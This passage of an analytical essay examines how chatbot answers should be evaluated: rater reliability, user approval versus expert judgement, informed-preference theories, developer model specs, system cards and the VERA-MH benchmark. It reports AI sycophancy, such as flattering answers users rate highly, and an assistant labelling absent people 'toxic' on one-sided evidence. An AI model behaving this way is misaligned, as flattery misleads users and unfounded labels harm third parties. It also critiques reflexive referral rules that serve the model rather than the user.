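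| Jafari and colleagues | The same ratings, all scales together | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.15 |
| Bentley and colleagues | Conversations, on five aspects of safety | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.77 |
| Kiuchi and colleagues | Whole sessions, on four of five scales | ICC for one rater | 0.20 to 0.26 |
| Kiuchi and colleagues | The same four scales | ICC for a panel average | 0.79 to 0.84 |
| OpenAI | Answers, desirable or not | Raw agreement | 71% to 77% |

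The table can't serve as a ranking because OpenAI's percentages include agreement by chance, while VERA-MH's 0.77 is corrected for it. If clinicians judged half the answers desirable, two of them guessing at that rate would agree 50% of the time. Raw agreement of 74% would then correspond to a chance-corrected score of (0.74 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.48. If they judged 80% of the answers desirable, chance agreement would be 68% and the corrected score would be 0.19. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the split between desirable and undesirable verdicts, so we can't convert its percentages.

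The contrast between the psychiatrists and the VERA-MH clinicians is more reliable, because both studies report Krippendorff's alpha. One used the version for ordered scores and the other the version for categories, but this is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.15 against 0.77. The narrower questions, more varied material and shared training are more plausible reasons.

### What a larger panel can fix

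A panel can be reliable even when its members aren't. The formula for averaging three Alexa annotators' scores is a case of the Spearman–Brown formula, which covers *k* raters with a single-rater reliability of *r*:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With nine raters and a single-rater reliability of 0.25, the formula gives 9 × 0.25 / (1 + 8 × 0.25) = 2.25 / 3 = 0.75. The raters' individual errors partly cancel out, but whatever the raters share remains. The table applies the formula to some published figures.

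| Rating | One rater | Average of three | Average of nine | Raters needed to reach 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening (psychiatrists) | 0.295 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 8 |
| Worked example | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 9 |
| Boundaries (psychiatrists) | 0.087 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 32 |
| Softening sustain talk (counselling experts) | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 97 |

The last row is the counselling scale omitted from the earlier comparison. "Sustain talk" is what a client says in favour of not changing, and the experts rated how well the counsellor responded to it. They also described the simulated clients as compliant, with little resistance or ambivalence, so there was often hardly anything for the counsellor to soften. More realistic clients would help more with that problem than hiring 97 experts.

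The reliabilities that Kiuchi and colleagues report for panel averages are also somewhat inflated. Single-rater ICCs of 0.20 to 0.26 give panel-average ICCs of 0.79 to 0.84 if all 15 experts rate every session. Each session had about nine ratings, which lowers the range to roughly 0.69 to 0.76 under the same formula. The researchers say that their figures summarise an incomplete set of ratings and don't directly estimate the reliability of the averages they used.

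Jafari and colleagues argue that larger panels can't resolve disagreements between frameworks. A larger panel would make the average more stable, because another large panel from the same profession would have a similar mix of views. But a stable average may still describe a position that nobody holds. If psychiatrist A scores an answer 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C scores it 2, the average is 3. On the published scale, a 3 means the answer has a partial disclaimer but is still slightly too directive, which neither psychiatrist said.

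The formula also assumes that the raters' errors are independent. Ten clinicians who trained at the same company may share a mistake, and adding more colleagues from that company won't remove it from their average.

### Noise can look like disagreement with users

As with the Alexa annotators, unreliable ratings also limit how closely experts can match users. If the underlying judgements of users and experts are identical, the highest correlation we should expect between their scores is:

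expected correlation = √(reliability of expert ratings × reliability of user ratings)

Suppose one expert's ratings have a reliability of 0.25 and the users' ratings have a reliability of 0.8. Even if both groups value exactly the same things, the expected correlation between their ratings is √(0.25 × 0.8), or about 0.45. This effect is called attenuation. A researcher who found a correlation of 0.4 might conclude that users and experts want different answers, when noise caused nearly all the shortfall from 1.

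Averaging nine experts' ratings raises their reliability to 0.75 and the expected correlation to √(0.75 × 0.8), or 0.77. If the observed correlation stayed at 0.4, the case for a real difference would be much stronger. Most of the health studies had few experts per answer, and some didn't measure how reliable their lay ratings were, so a low correlation in such a study would be weak evidence of a real difference.

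The calculation assumes a reliability of 0.8 for users, which can't be checked directly when each user rates an answer only once. Some ICCs also count a judge's consistent strictness as error. Strictness of this kind doesn't affect a correlation, so using those ICCs makes the expected correlation too low. The formula also treats all differences between experts' ratings as noise. If some of them come from stable clinical frameworks, one expert might agree with users quite well while another doesn't.

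Random noise in ratings lowers the correlation between experts and users, but it doesn't push either group's average in one direction. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain the gap if users rate flattering answers higher than candid ones over hundreds of cases and a large panel of experts does the opposite. With only three experts, however, the panel's average could depend on which three the researchers chose.

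### Reliable judges can still be wrong

Ratings can be reliable without being valid, that is, without measuring what they are supposed to measure. If a rubric's only criterion were whether an answer contained a crisis number, raters would agree almost perfectly. They would also give full marks to an answer that supplied the number and then coldly ended the conversation.

Kiuchi and colleagues' AI judges show that scores can be consistent and still differ from those of experts. Four systems, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored each counselling session three times. Their empathy scores were highly consistent between runs (ICCs of 0.84 to 0.93), but GPT-5.5's averaged about a point higher than the experts' on a five-point scale. All four systems also rated the sessions' overall quality 1.2 to 1.9 points higher than the experts did. Running the same judge again would only have reproduced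 these differences. In their explanations, the AI judges often rewarded a respectful tone and quick planning, while the experts criticised shallow reflection of emotions and advice that came too directly.

Consistency among experts doesn't prove that they are right. To check, researchers would need evidence from outside the ratings, and for factual claims they often have it. For example, insulin isn't a painkiller, whichever framework a doctor prefers. Such evidence is harder to find for a reassuring answer about someone's marriage or mood, because its effects may take months to appear and may differ from person to person. Psychiatrist A said, for instance, that telling someone they are doing fine might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years.

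The indirect evidence on outcomes is discouraging. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Large and others in which clinicians' judgements of suicide risk predicted suicide only marginally better than chance. We therefore can't trust clinicians' judgement of an answer on the grounds that they can foresee what a patient will do. They may still be able to recognise a bad answer, since suicide is rare and hard to predict from any evidence. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, advice that passed a safety check also made no lasting difference to well-being.

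It is also unclear whether experts should hold an AI to the standards they apply to a clinician. Clinicians can see a patient's body language, know their history and arrange another appointment, and professional guidelines assume that they can. A chatbot may have only the text. A brief reassurance could be reasonable from a doctor who will see the patient again soon, but inadequate from a chatbot that may never hear from them again. Expert C demanded a disclaimer, which has no real equivalent for a human psychiatrist. Jafari and colleagues note that raters' opinions about whether AI should offer mental health support at all probably influence their scores.

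Experts would still disagree to some extent even if a person had written the responses. Kiuchi and colleagues adapted four of their scales from a manual for assessing human counsellors, and they cite studies in which raters with about 40 hours of training reached only fair reliability on some parts of it. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, in which agreement between clinicians ranged from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. Those clinicians were assessing actual patients, so they had far more information than a single message and reply provide.

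## Whose judgement should an evaluation treat as correct?

No single judge can settle everything that makes an answer appropriate. Users have the best claim to know what they want, and specialists know more about facts and likely consequences. Neither can speak for anyone else the advice will affect. The judgement an evaluation treats as correct should therefore depend on what the user asked and why, and different parts of an answer may need different judges.

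### The user

The case for the user rests on three premises:

1. An answer is appropriate only if it serves what this person is trying to do.
2. The person usually knows what that is better than anyone who reads the transcript.
3. Adults are entitled to make decisions about their own lives, including bad ones, so nobody else should overrule their verdict.

The second premise is usually true. Readers often can't tell what a user wanted if the user never wrote it down. One person, for example, asked for "simple steps to adopt" and meant a leadership style. But people can know exactly what they want and still misjudge whether an answer will help them get it. A patient who wants less pain may like a reply that recommends a useless remedy.

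How much a thumbs-up tells us depends on how often users also approve of bad answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of a chatbot's answers are good, and that users like 80% of the good answers and 70% of the bad ones. The chance that a liked answer is good is then:

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.56 / 0.77, or about 73%

That is barely more than the 70% we would have assumed without the thumbs-up. If users liked only 20% of the bad answers, the chance would be 90%. Approval is therefore better evidence when users can check the answer, for instance by running code, than when they ask who was right in an argument.

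The third premise is mistaken because having the right to decide doesn't make a person's decision correct. A surgeon can respect a patient's refusal of an operation and still think the refusal is a mistake. Similarly, a specialist who marks an answer as inappropriate doesn't stop the user from acting on it.

Someone who sides with users could reply that developers use evaluations to decide how the next model will answer. If they train it to avoid answers that users like and specialists dislike, later users can't choose those answers. This is a fair objection, but it applies more to some changes than others. A model that refuses to discuss diagnoses takes something away from users, but if a model mentions the other side of a quarrel, they can ignore it.

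#### What choices reveal

Another argument for relying on users' judgement is that people's choices show what they value. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) question this assumption in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, a theoretical paper about media platforms. They imagine a platform that aims only to make its users better off but can observe only their behaviour. Each user has an impulsive side, which is drawn to the next item, and a reflective side, which considers whether continuing is worth the time. When the impulsive side prevails, the user continues even if the reflective side would have stopped.

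A simplified example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose each item takes time worth 1 unit to a user and gives them 0.8 units of value on reflection, so they lose 0.2 units per item. If they impulsively continue to another item half the time, they see 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 items on average and lose 0.4 units. If the platform finds content that makes them continue 90% of the time, they see 10 items on average and lose 2 units. Another user might also see 10 items but get 1.5 units of value from each, gaining 5 units overall. The platform would record the same engagement for both users.

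Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that more engagement can make users better or worse off, depending on what the platform changed to get it. Even a well-intentioned platform can make users worse off if it can't tell whether they chose on impulse or after reflection.

Unlike another minute of scrolling, a thumbs-up at least means the user stopped to give a verdict. But return visits to a chatbot, like scrolling, are hard to interpret. Someone who comes back after every quarrel may have found a good adviser, or may just want to hear again that they were right.

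Letting the user decide doesn't settle which answer is correct when the user's own judgements conflict. OpenAI has a rule for one such conflict in its Model Spec, a public document about how it wants its models to behave. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes a user who tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a lava cake, the model should check with them first. If they say they want it despite their earlier instruction, the model should order it, so the later choice takes priority once the user has noticed the conflict. thezvi thinks people should be able to make such instructions to themselves more binding.

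### The expert

The argument for the expert is that the quality of advice depends partly on what will happen if someone follows it, and a specialist who has seen many similar cases can often predict this better than a user who has seen one. A specialist can also spot a false statement that the user has no reason to doubt. This argument requires only that experts know something relevant that the user doesn't, not that they are wiser than other people.

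The case for relying on expert judgement extends only as far as the expert's knowledge. A cardiologist may know how much a drug reduces the risk of a stroke, but cardiology can't determine how much tiredness a patient should accept in exchange. Experience of typical cases can also mislead an expert when the user's case is unusual. As Jafari and colleagues point out, the same answer may help one person and harm another because of characteristics that the evaluator can't see.

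Professional norms are also a problem, because some protect the professional or suit only human professionals. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants its assistant to have, discusses the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". Anthropic worries that a model trained to follow this rule even when it doesn't serve the person could learn to care more about covering itself than about meeting the person's needs. A model trained on expert ratings could learn the same thing if the experts deduct points for every missing referral.

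People who favour expert judgement can still reject some professional rules. They can ask why a profession adopted a rule and whether that reason applies to a chatbot. Therapists avoid diagnosing people they haven't examined because they could easily be wrong, and that reason applies at least as strongly to a chatbot that sees only text. But a rule meant to protect a clinic from lawsuits may have no bearing on whether an answer helps the user.

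Telling experts more about the user's background might settle some of their disagreements, but not a dispute about whether safety matters more than keeping the user engaged. If experts agree on the facts and the likely effects of each answer but still prefer different answers, they probably disagree about values, and their training gives them less authority on values.

### The user with better information

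Users may lack facts, and experts may impose their own priorities. One way to avoid both problems is to ask what the user would want if they knew more. The philosopher Peter Railton developed a version of this idea, called an ideal-adviser theory, in two 1986 papers, *Moral Realism* and *Facts and Values*. On his account, something is good for a person if a fully informed and rational version of that person would want their actual self to want it.

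Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated, or that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie, whom Railton calls Lonnie-Plus, would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead. If a chatbot had recommended milk, the actual Lonnie might well have given the answer a thumbs-up.

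The standard in this account is what Lonnie-Plus wants for Lonnie, which may differ from what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself. Someone who knows a city perfectly doesn't need a map, but would want their uninformed self to have one. The standard also depends on the individual. If two people had the same facts but cared about different things, their informed selves could recommend different answers to the same question.

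#### Could such an adviser exist?

David Sobel raised several difficulties in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). To compare the lives open to someone, the adviser would have to know what each is like to live. A description may not be enough, and if the adviser experienced the lives instead, each would change how the next one felt. One of Sobel's examples is an Amish person who doesn't know what other options society offers. Someone who had already lived those other lives couldn't experience the Amish person's life in the same way.

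The adviser could forget each life before starting the next, then remember them all at the end. But it isn't clear that a person with so many conflicting memories would be a reliable judge. Sobel also suggests that a perfectly informed adviser might see our limited lives as we would see life after a severe brain injury, and decide that we would be better off dead.

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati argues that becoming fully informed would change someone's character and concerns. She asks why the advice of a person so different from me should have authority about what is good for me. She also doubts that any one person could appreciate all the facts, because what we can appreciate depends partly on what we are like.

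Railton distinguishes what the adviser wants for themselves from what they want for the actual person. This helps a little with Rosati's objection, because Lonnie needn't share the tastes of his adviser, Lonnie-Plus. It doesn't fully answer the objection, since Lonnie-Plus's altered character could still affect what he wants for Lonnie.

Reflective endorsement, the approval a user would still give after learning the relevant facts and consequences and thinking them over, is a more modest standard that avoids much of the trouble. Lonnie would still be the same person after learning that milk worsens dehydration. In *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996), Rosati herself suggests that the conditions for ideal judgement should be ones that the actual person would accept as authoritative. Most users would presumably agree that they judge medical advice better when they know the side effects.

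The philosophers' objections are more serious when a user asks whether to leave a marriage or have a child. The decision may change what the user cares about, and they cannot learn in advance from facts alone how they will feel. Two well-informed versions of the same user could still disagree about what to do.

Evaluators also can't observe reflective endorsement, so they have to guess at it. A specialist who thinks a user should apologise may conclude that the user would want to apologise if they thought harder. The specialist is then judging the response by their own opinion. Evaluators can reduce this risk by stating which fact they think would change the user's mind. The claim that a user would regret a decision if they knew that two drugs interact is much easier to check than the claim that they would regret it if they were wiser.

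Users also cannot correct a false belief through reflection if they have no reason to doubt it. Asking them again later, without correcting the belief, would measure lasting approval rather than reflective endorsement.

### The standards developers have published

OpenAI and Anthropic have published standards that draw on the idea of the informed user, but both companies warn their models not to decide for people. OpenAI released its current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI describes faithfulness to intent as the foundation of its approach, and facilitating agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

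In a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says it wants its model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. For example, the model can raise the possibility that a user might later regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat this prediction as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI rejects both a model that follows instructions only literally or "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what someone "really" wants, which risks paternalism.

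This gives reflective endorsement a limited role. If the assistant predicts that the user will regret the email, it has a reason to mention the risk, but not to refuse to send the email. An evaluator following the same principle would ask whether the answer helped the user consider the risk, and wouldn't mark the answer down because the user sent the email anyway.

OpenAI also limits what user feedback can show. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the company treats users' comments and context as evidence of the style they prefer. Users can also ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. thezvi quotes an example in which a user says in one conversation that they are a committed Democrat, then asks about a Supreme Court decision in a later one. OpenAI's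 preferred reply gives both supporters' and critics' arguments, while its bad example quietly adopts a Democratic slant.

That example is fairly easy, since hardly anyone would defend the slanted reply to a plain request for news. thezvi complains that many of the new examples are like this and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The five values often conflict, and an evaluator still needs to know what to do when care for someone's feelings conflicts with telling them something they would rather not hear.

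In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) already aimed to maximise users' autonomy as far as was "safe and feasible", and made as many rules as possible easy to override, partly to avoid being paternalistic. thezvi considers the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice.

#### Anthropic's standard

Anthropic lists five things for Claude to consider: what the person wants from this interaction, the goals behind the request, their unstated standards, their autonomy and their well-being. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices. If they want the bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is unwise, Claude can object but should respect their choice.

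Anthropic considers relying on Claude acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but that is less likely if they have said they want to improve their own skills. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and says it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interest to their long-term detriment.

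Well-being is a separate item on the list, so the standard isn't based only on what the user would choose. Claude is supposed to draw on "humanity’s accumulated wisdom" rather than impose its own idea of a good life. Anthropic takes that wisdom to include the views that flattery is corrosive and moralising is disrespectful. Amanda Askell, the document's main author, similarly says in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that telling someone something hard to hear can be a way of caring for them, if it isn't harsh. These generalisations about flattery and moralising are reasonable, but people who accept both will still disagree about when frankness turns into moralising.

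#### Values that each person has to discover

In their study of Claude's users, Sharma and colleagues take a stronger position on autonomy, arguing that each person must discover their own values. They cite the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who tried to restore his clients' ability to sense and act on their values. An AI that replaces a user's value judgements with its own therefore risks disempowering that user, even if its help is well meant.

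They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could mislead the person about whether endangered species live there, get the facts right but pressure them into putting economic needs above the forest, or write a public comment for them that doesn't express their view. On this account, an expert can identify the false claim about the species but has no special authority to say how much the forest should matter.

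By "values" the researchers mean lasting principles rather than momentary wants, so a thumbs-up doesn't necessarily express them. They also don't treat all deference as harmful, since people sometimes hand over decisions willingly. An evaluator would need to know whether the user deferred because of their values, which a transcript may not show. The researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment because they often couldn't observe users' values.

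The position also leaves out harm to other people. A person may discover that they sincerely value winning at any cost. An answer that helped them humiliate a colleague could fit the facts and their values perfectly and still be bad because of what it did to the colleague. Sharma and colleagues were defining when a user is disempowered, not everything that can be wrong with an answer, so their definition is limited as an evaluation target.

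A developer can also judge responses against its own guidelines. OpenAI's alignment blog reports how well models comply with its Model Spec, and the later GPT-5 models in its comparison scored in the mid-to-high 80s. Such a test shows whether a company's models do what it intended, but not whether it intended the right thing. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version of the Model Spec.

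### Measured outcomes

If an answer is supposed to help someone, we could measure whether it did instead of asking users or experts to judge it. The outcome can show that a confident user or expert was wrong. Shoppers who had been happy with an assistant's advice, for example, later learned that their purchase didn't meet their needs.

But outcomes are slow to arrive and other events affect them. A person who follows advice about their career may be happier six months later because they moved house. Researchers can deal with this by randomly assigning people to different kinds of answer, but small effects require large groups. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is:

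people needed in each group ≈ 16 / *d*²

Here *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and the formula gives the group size needed for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance threshold. For a difference of 0.1, each group needs about 1,600 people. Even then, the experiment would only compare two ways of answering on average. It wouldn't show which answer was right for a particular person, so developers couldn't use it to label the answers in a test set.

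Someone also has to choose what to measure. If a chatbot's advice led more couples to stay together, that might be good for couples who have drifted apart but bad for someone whose partner is violent. On a measure of happiness, a comforting falsehood would count as a success if nobody ever discovered it. Data can show how each kind of answer affects these measures, but not which measure matters most.

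In mental health, measuring outcomes can also depend on the user's judgement. Jafari and colleagues note that the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, relies on patients' self-reports, and that clinicians rarely treat it as definitive on its own. Doctors use biological tests mainly to rule out other explanations or guide treatment. An improved PHQ-9 score is still more informative than a thumbs-up because it reflects reported symptoms rather than whether the person liked the answer, but it also depends on how that person sees their own condition.

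Outcomes are still relevant, although these problems limit how developers can use them. If a well-run trial found that people who received a certain kind of reassurance delayed seeking treatment and became more ill, neither users' approval nor therapists' praise would be a good reason to keep giving it.

### People who never see the answer

A user who asks how to deal with a sister, an employee or a former partner is asking about someone who won't get to rate the reply. Reflective endorsement doesn't necessarily help that person, because a fully informed user might still want advice on hiding money in a divorce. Railton recognised this limit in *Moral Realism*, which gives separate accounts of what is good for a person and what is morally right, the second of which takes everyone's interests into account.

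A response can harm an absent person the user describes, even when it gives the user no practical advice. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude labelled people "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive" based only on the user's description, and told the user what to do about the relationship. Some of those labels may have been accurate, but the people described had no chance to dispute them.

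One could object that an assistant works for its user, as a lawyer works for a client. If it gave everyone else an equal say, users couldn't rely on it to take their side in, for instance, a dispute with a landlord. Anthropic tries to address this concern by distinguishing the people whose instructions Claude follows from those whose interests it should consider. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party but not represent their interests. Newsroom America reports that care, one of OpenAI's five values, likewise includes attending to the circumstances of those affected.

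To take an absent person's interests into account, evaluators would do better to judge whether the answer treats that person fairly, given how little the assistant knows about them, than to ask for their approval. A partner who has behaved badly will probably dislike an answer that points this out, and asking for their rating would only replace one interested party's judgement with another's.

### Four cases

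The judges agree on some questions much more than on others. The table gives four invented requests, each with two possible replies.

| Request | One reply | Another reply |
|---|---|---|
| I take warfarin, a blood thinner. Can I take ibuprofen for my back? | A couple of tablets should be fine. | The combination can cause serious bleeding, so ask a pharmacist about an alternative. |
| I walked out after a quarrel with my partner and stayed away all night. Was I right? | Yes. You protected yourself from someone controlling. | You may have needed space, but your partner may have been frightened when they didn't hear from you. |
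| My father died in hospital last night. I should have been with him. | I'm so sorry. He knew that you loved him. | Guilt like this is common, and a grief counsellor can help. |
| What do you think of my poem? | It's moving and ready to publish. | The ending works, but the opening relies on familiar images. |

#### The medication question

Someone in pain may prefer to hear that the tablets are fine. A pharmacist would choose the answer that warns about the bleeding risk, and so would almost any user who learned about that risk, so expert judgement and reflective endorsement agree. Sobel's and Rosati's objections are weak here because one fact is enough to change the user's mind, and learning it doesn't change who they are.

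Most people who took the tablets might avoid a serious bleed and keep approving of the reassuring reply. An evaluation should therefore treat the pharmacist's judgement of the risk as correct, regardless of users' ratings.

The user is still the better judge of whether the warning was understandable, and also has a say in how much risk is worth taking. Someone near the end of life might accept a higher risk of bleeding for a few comfortable days. A pharmacist could disagree without knowing better than the patient how much those days matter to the patient.

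#### The quarrel

Here the judges are more likely to disagree. The user may approve of the reply that takes their side, while the partner would probably choose the one that mentions them. A counsellor would be less partial but, having heard only one account, can't know who was right. The counsellor can still see that "controlling" is a serious accusation to make on so little evidence.

Evaluators can therefore be more confident in judging how the chatbot reached its verdict than in judging the verdict itself. They could mark down the first reply for judging an absent person without evidence, even if the user was right to leave. They should also leave the decision about the relationship to the user, since specialists don't know better than the user what the user wants from it.

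The assessment could be different if the user had written that their partner checks their phone and threatens them. A specialist in domestic abuse would know that contacting the partner might be dangerous. The second reply could then be harmful, because it encourages sympathy for the partner and doesn't address the user's safety. The partner still has interests, but their disapproval of the advice shouldn't count against it. An evaluation that always preferred replies that present both sides would misjudge this case.

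#### The bereavement

User approval deserves much more weight when an answer is meant to comfort. If the reply about the father's love consoles the person, it has given them much of what they needed. The advice to see a counsellor may be sound, but on the first night after a death it could sound like an attempt to end the conversation. A professional who always rated referrals highly would be applying a useful norm too soon.

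The chatbot doesn't know what the father knew. Most people would take the sentence as a conventional kindness, but a developer with strict standards of honesty might prefer "Everything you've written shows how much you loved him", which offers comfort without claiming anything about what he knew.

The case also shows why reflective endorsement differs from giving the user every fact. Suppose the father had been in pain at the end. The informed version of the user knows this, but might still want their grieving self to hear about it later, or only if they ask. If the user asks whether an earlier ambulance would have saved him, they are requesting a fact, so a soothing falsehood is no longer appropriate. The clinician's judgement would also deserve much more weight if there were signs that the user might harm themselves.

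#### The poem

The right judge depends on the poem's purpose, which isn't clear from the request for feedback. If the poem is for a grandmother's birthday, she and the writer can decide whether it succeeds, and a poet's complaint about familiar images hardly matters. If the writer wants to submit it to a magazine, an editor knows much more about its chances, and the reply that calls it ready to publish could lead to a needless rejection.

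Editors' taste doesn't have the same kind of authority as a pharmacist's knowledge of bleeding risks. Several editors might reject a poem that another would print, and a writer may keep an unfashionable line because they like it. An expert could fairly mark down a response for claiming that the poem is ready to publish, but let the writer decide whether the line is beautiful.

The subject of a question therefore can't determine by itself what an evaluation should treat as correct, because two people can send the same poem with the same request and need different answers. If neither the request nor the earlier conversation shows what the poem is for, the best reply may be to ask, following Anthropic's advice for genuinely ambiguous requests.

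## How can an evaluation use both judgements?

An evaluation can use user approval and expert judgement for different purposes and report the results separately. A single combined score is easier to use, but it can hide serious disagreements between users and experts.

### Four ways to combine them

The simplest method is to average the two scores. Suppose users give a flattering answer 4.8 out of 5 and a candid one 3.6, while experts give them 2.8 and 4.0. Both answers then average 3.8. Averaging assumes that a point of approval makes up for a point of expert criticism, which may be reasonable for feedback on a poem but not for advice about a dangerous combination of drugs. It also gives more influence to the group whose scores vary more. If users' ratings range from 2 to 5 and experts' only from 4 to 5, users will mostly decide the ranking. Developers can rescale the scores to correct this,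 but if the experts' scores differ mainly by chance, rescaling magnifies the noise.

Developers can instead require a model to pass expert review before release, however much users like it. This assumes that experts can recognise a failure and that they see enough cases to find one. If they review *n* independent conversations and find no serious fault, the true rate of serious faults could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 300 conversations that is 1%, which would affect many people in a product with hundreds of millions of users. And if the developer releases whichever passing model users like best, users may have preferred it for flattery that the experts tolerated.

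In a third arrangement, experts write the rubric and users supply the context, such as whether a poem is for a grandmother or a magazine. This works only if the experts anticipate the important faults and whoever applies the rubric receives the context.

Developers could also send highly approved answers on sensitive subjects to experts, since Claude's users gave above-average ratings to some risky conversations. But approval alone is a poor filter. Suppose 3% of 10,000 rated conversations contain harmful flattery, and users approve of 90% of those and 80% of the rest. Experts would have 8,030 approved conversations to read, and only 270 (3.4%) would contain harmful flattery.

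An automated filter that caught 80% of the harmful cases and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would leave experts with 604 conversations to read, of which 216 (36%) would be harmful. Experts should also read a sample of the conversations that users disliked or the filter passed. Otherwise they would never see a response that coldly dismisses the user, or learn which harmful cases the filter misses.

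### What OpenAI changed after April 2025

OpenAI responded to the withdrawn GPT-4o update by tightening its requirements for release. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress. In May 2025, it promised to treat these problems, along with reliability and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch. It also promised to act on proxy measurements or testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

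The company also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its pre-deployment checks and would give more weight to hands-on testing by its staff. For some launches it planned an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which interested users could comment on a model before its release. Volunteers may not be typical users, but they can explain what they dislike, which a thumbs-down doesn't record.

Under these rules, the testers who found the April model slightly off would have had more influence. But OpenAI didn't say how strong a warning has to be, or who decides when testers and users disagree. The testers are also experts in how OpenAI wants its models to behave, so they may be no better than other laypeople at recognising bad marriage advice.

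### Whose judgement system cards use

Developers describe a new model's tests in a document called a system card. Many of these tests check whether the model's answers follow the developer's own policy. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update that reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. For the update's new tests of mental health and emotional reliance, OpenAI used language models to check whether answers broke its policies. The experts' views affect these scores only if OpenAI has written them into the policies or the grading models' instructions.

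OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a more demanding version, in which simulated users hold long conversations with the model. The score is the share of the assistant's messages that comply with policy. For the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reported 99.1% on mental health and 85.6% on self-harm, and it says Astra improved on both. Even with a high score, many conversations can contain a violation. If each conversation had 20 replies and violations were independent, 99.1% compliance would mean about 17% of conversations had at least one.

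That figure wouldn't apply to ordinary use, because OpenAI chose difficult cases. OpenAI explains in its GPT-5.1 system card that measurements from live use can show how common a problem is, while its tests before launch are closer to a worst case.

HealthBench, a set of health tests that OpenAI also reports for Astra, measures answers against clinicians' judgement. Longer answers have more opportunities to meet its criteria, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. On HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' own tasks, a model loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. The comparisons of doctors and chatbots could have used a similar correction, although a fixed penalty applies equally to padding and to a warning that the patient needed.

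Users have a narrower role, which is to flag factual errors. OpenAI collects ChatGPT conversations in which users have done this, then checks whether a new model repeats the error or makes another. Because the check relies on errors that users noticed, it can't detect flattery that they enjoyed. The health and factual tests for Astra don't include a separate sycophancy score, though Astra's developer may have tested for sycophancy without publishing the result.

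Other developers combine several kinds of test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers user wellbeing, mental health and political even-handedness as well as compliance with its usage policy. Google publishes sycophancy results for Gemini 4 Argon, but thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, complains that Google changes the measure and the older model used for comparison so that Argon always comes out ahead.

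### How VERA-MH turns clinical criteria into a score

VERA-MH, the test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, is a detailed example of experts writing a rubric for an automated judge. Belli and colleagues describe three stages:

1. **Simulation.** Clinicians set the mix of risk levels among 100 invented users: 30 high, 30 medium, 30 low and 10 with no risk. The researchers assigned other traits at random, such as social isolation and willingness to disclose. A language model plays each user in two separate conversations with the chatbot, each up to 30 turns long.
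2. **Judging.** Another language model answers the rubric's questions one at a time, starting with the most harmful fault in each of the five areas of safety. When it finds a fault, it records the matching rating and moves to the next area. The chatbot gets "Best Practice" in an area only if the judge finds no fault there.
3. **Rating.** The researchers calculate how often the chatbot received each of the four ratings in each area. This gives 20 numbers, with no overall score.

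For example, a simulated user might write that their family would be better off without them, and the chatbot might reply kindly and give a crisis number. If the chatbot never asks whether the user is thinking about suicide, the judge rates it "High Potential for Harm" for failing to confirm the risk, even if it did well elsewhere. Bentley and colleagues tested an earlier version with GPT-4o as the judge, which found this fault in half of the 90 conversations.

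Asking the judge one question at a time shows developers which behaviour to change. Early versions gave the judge the whole rubric at once, and the researchers couldn't tell why it had chosen a rating. They could have asked it to explain, but they doubted they could trust its explanations. The current method stops at the first fault in each area, so it can miss a less serious one.

An automated judge like this reproduces whichever judgement its designers chose as the target. Bentley and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with the majority verdict of the three clinicians who read each conversation. The clinicians split two to one on 25% of the ratings, and in those cases the majority verdict leaves out the dissenter's view. The same language model could have judged user approval if the researchers had written questions to predict a thumbs-up and checked the answers against users' ratings.

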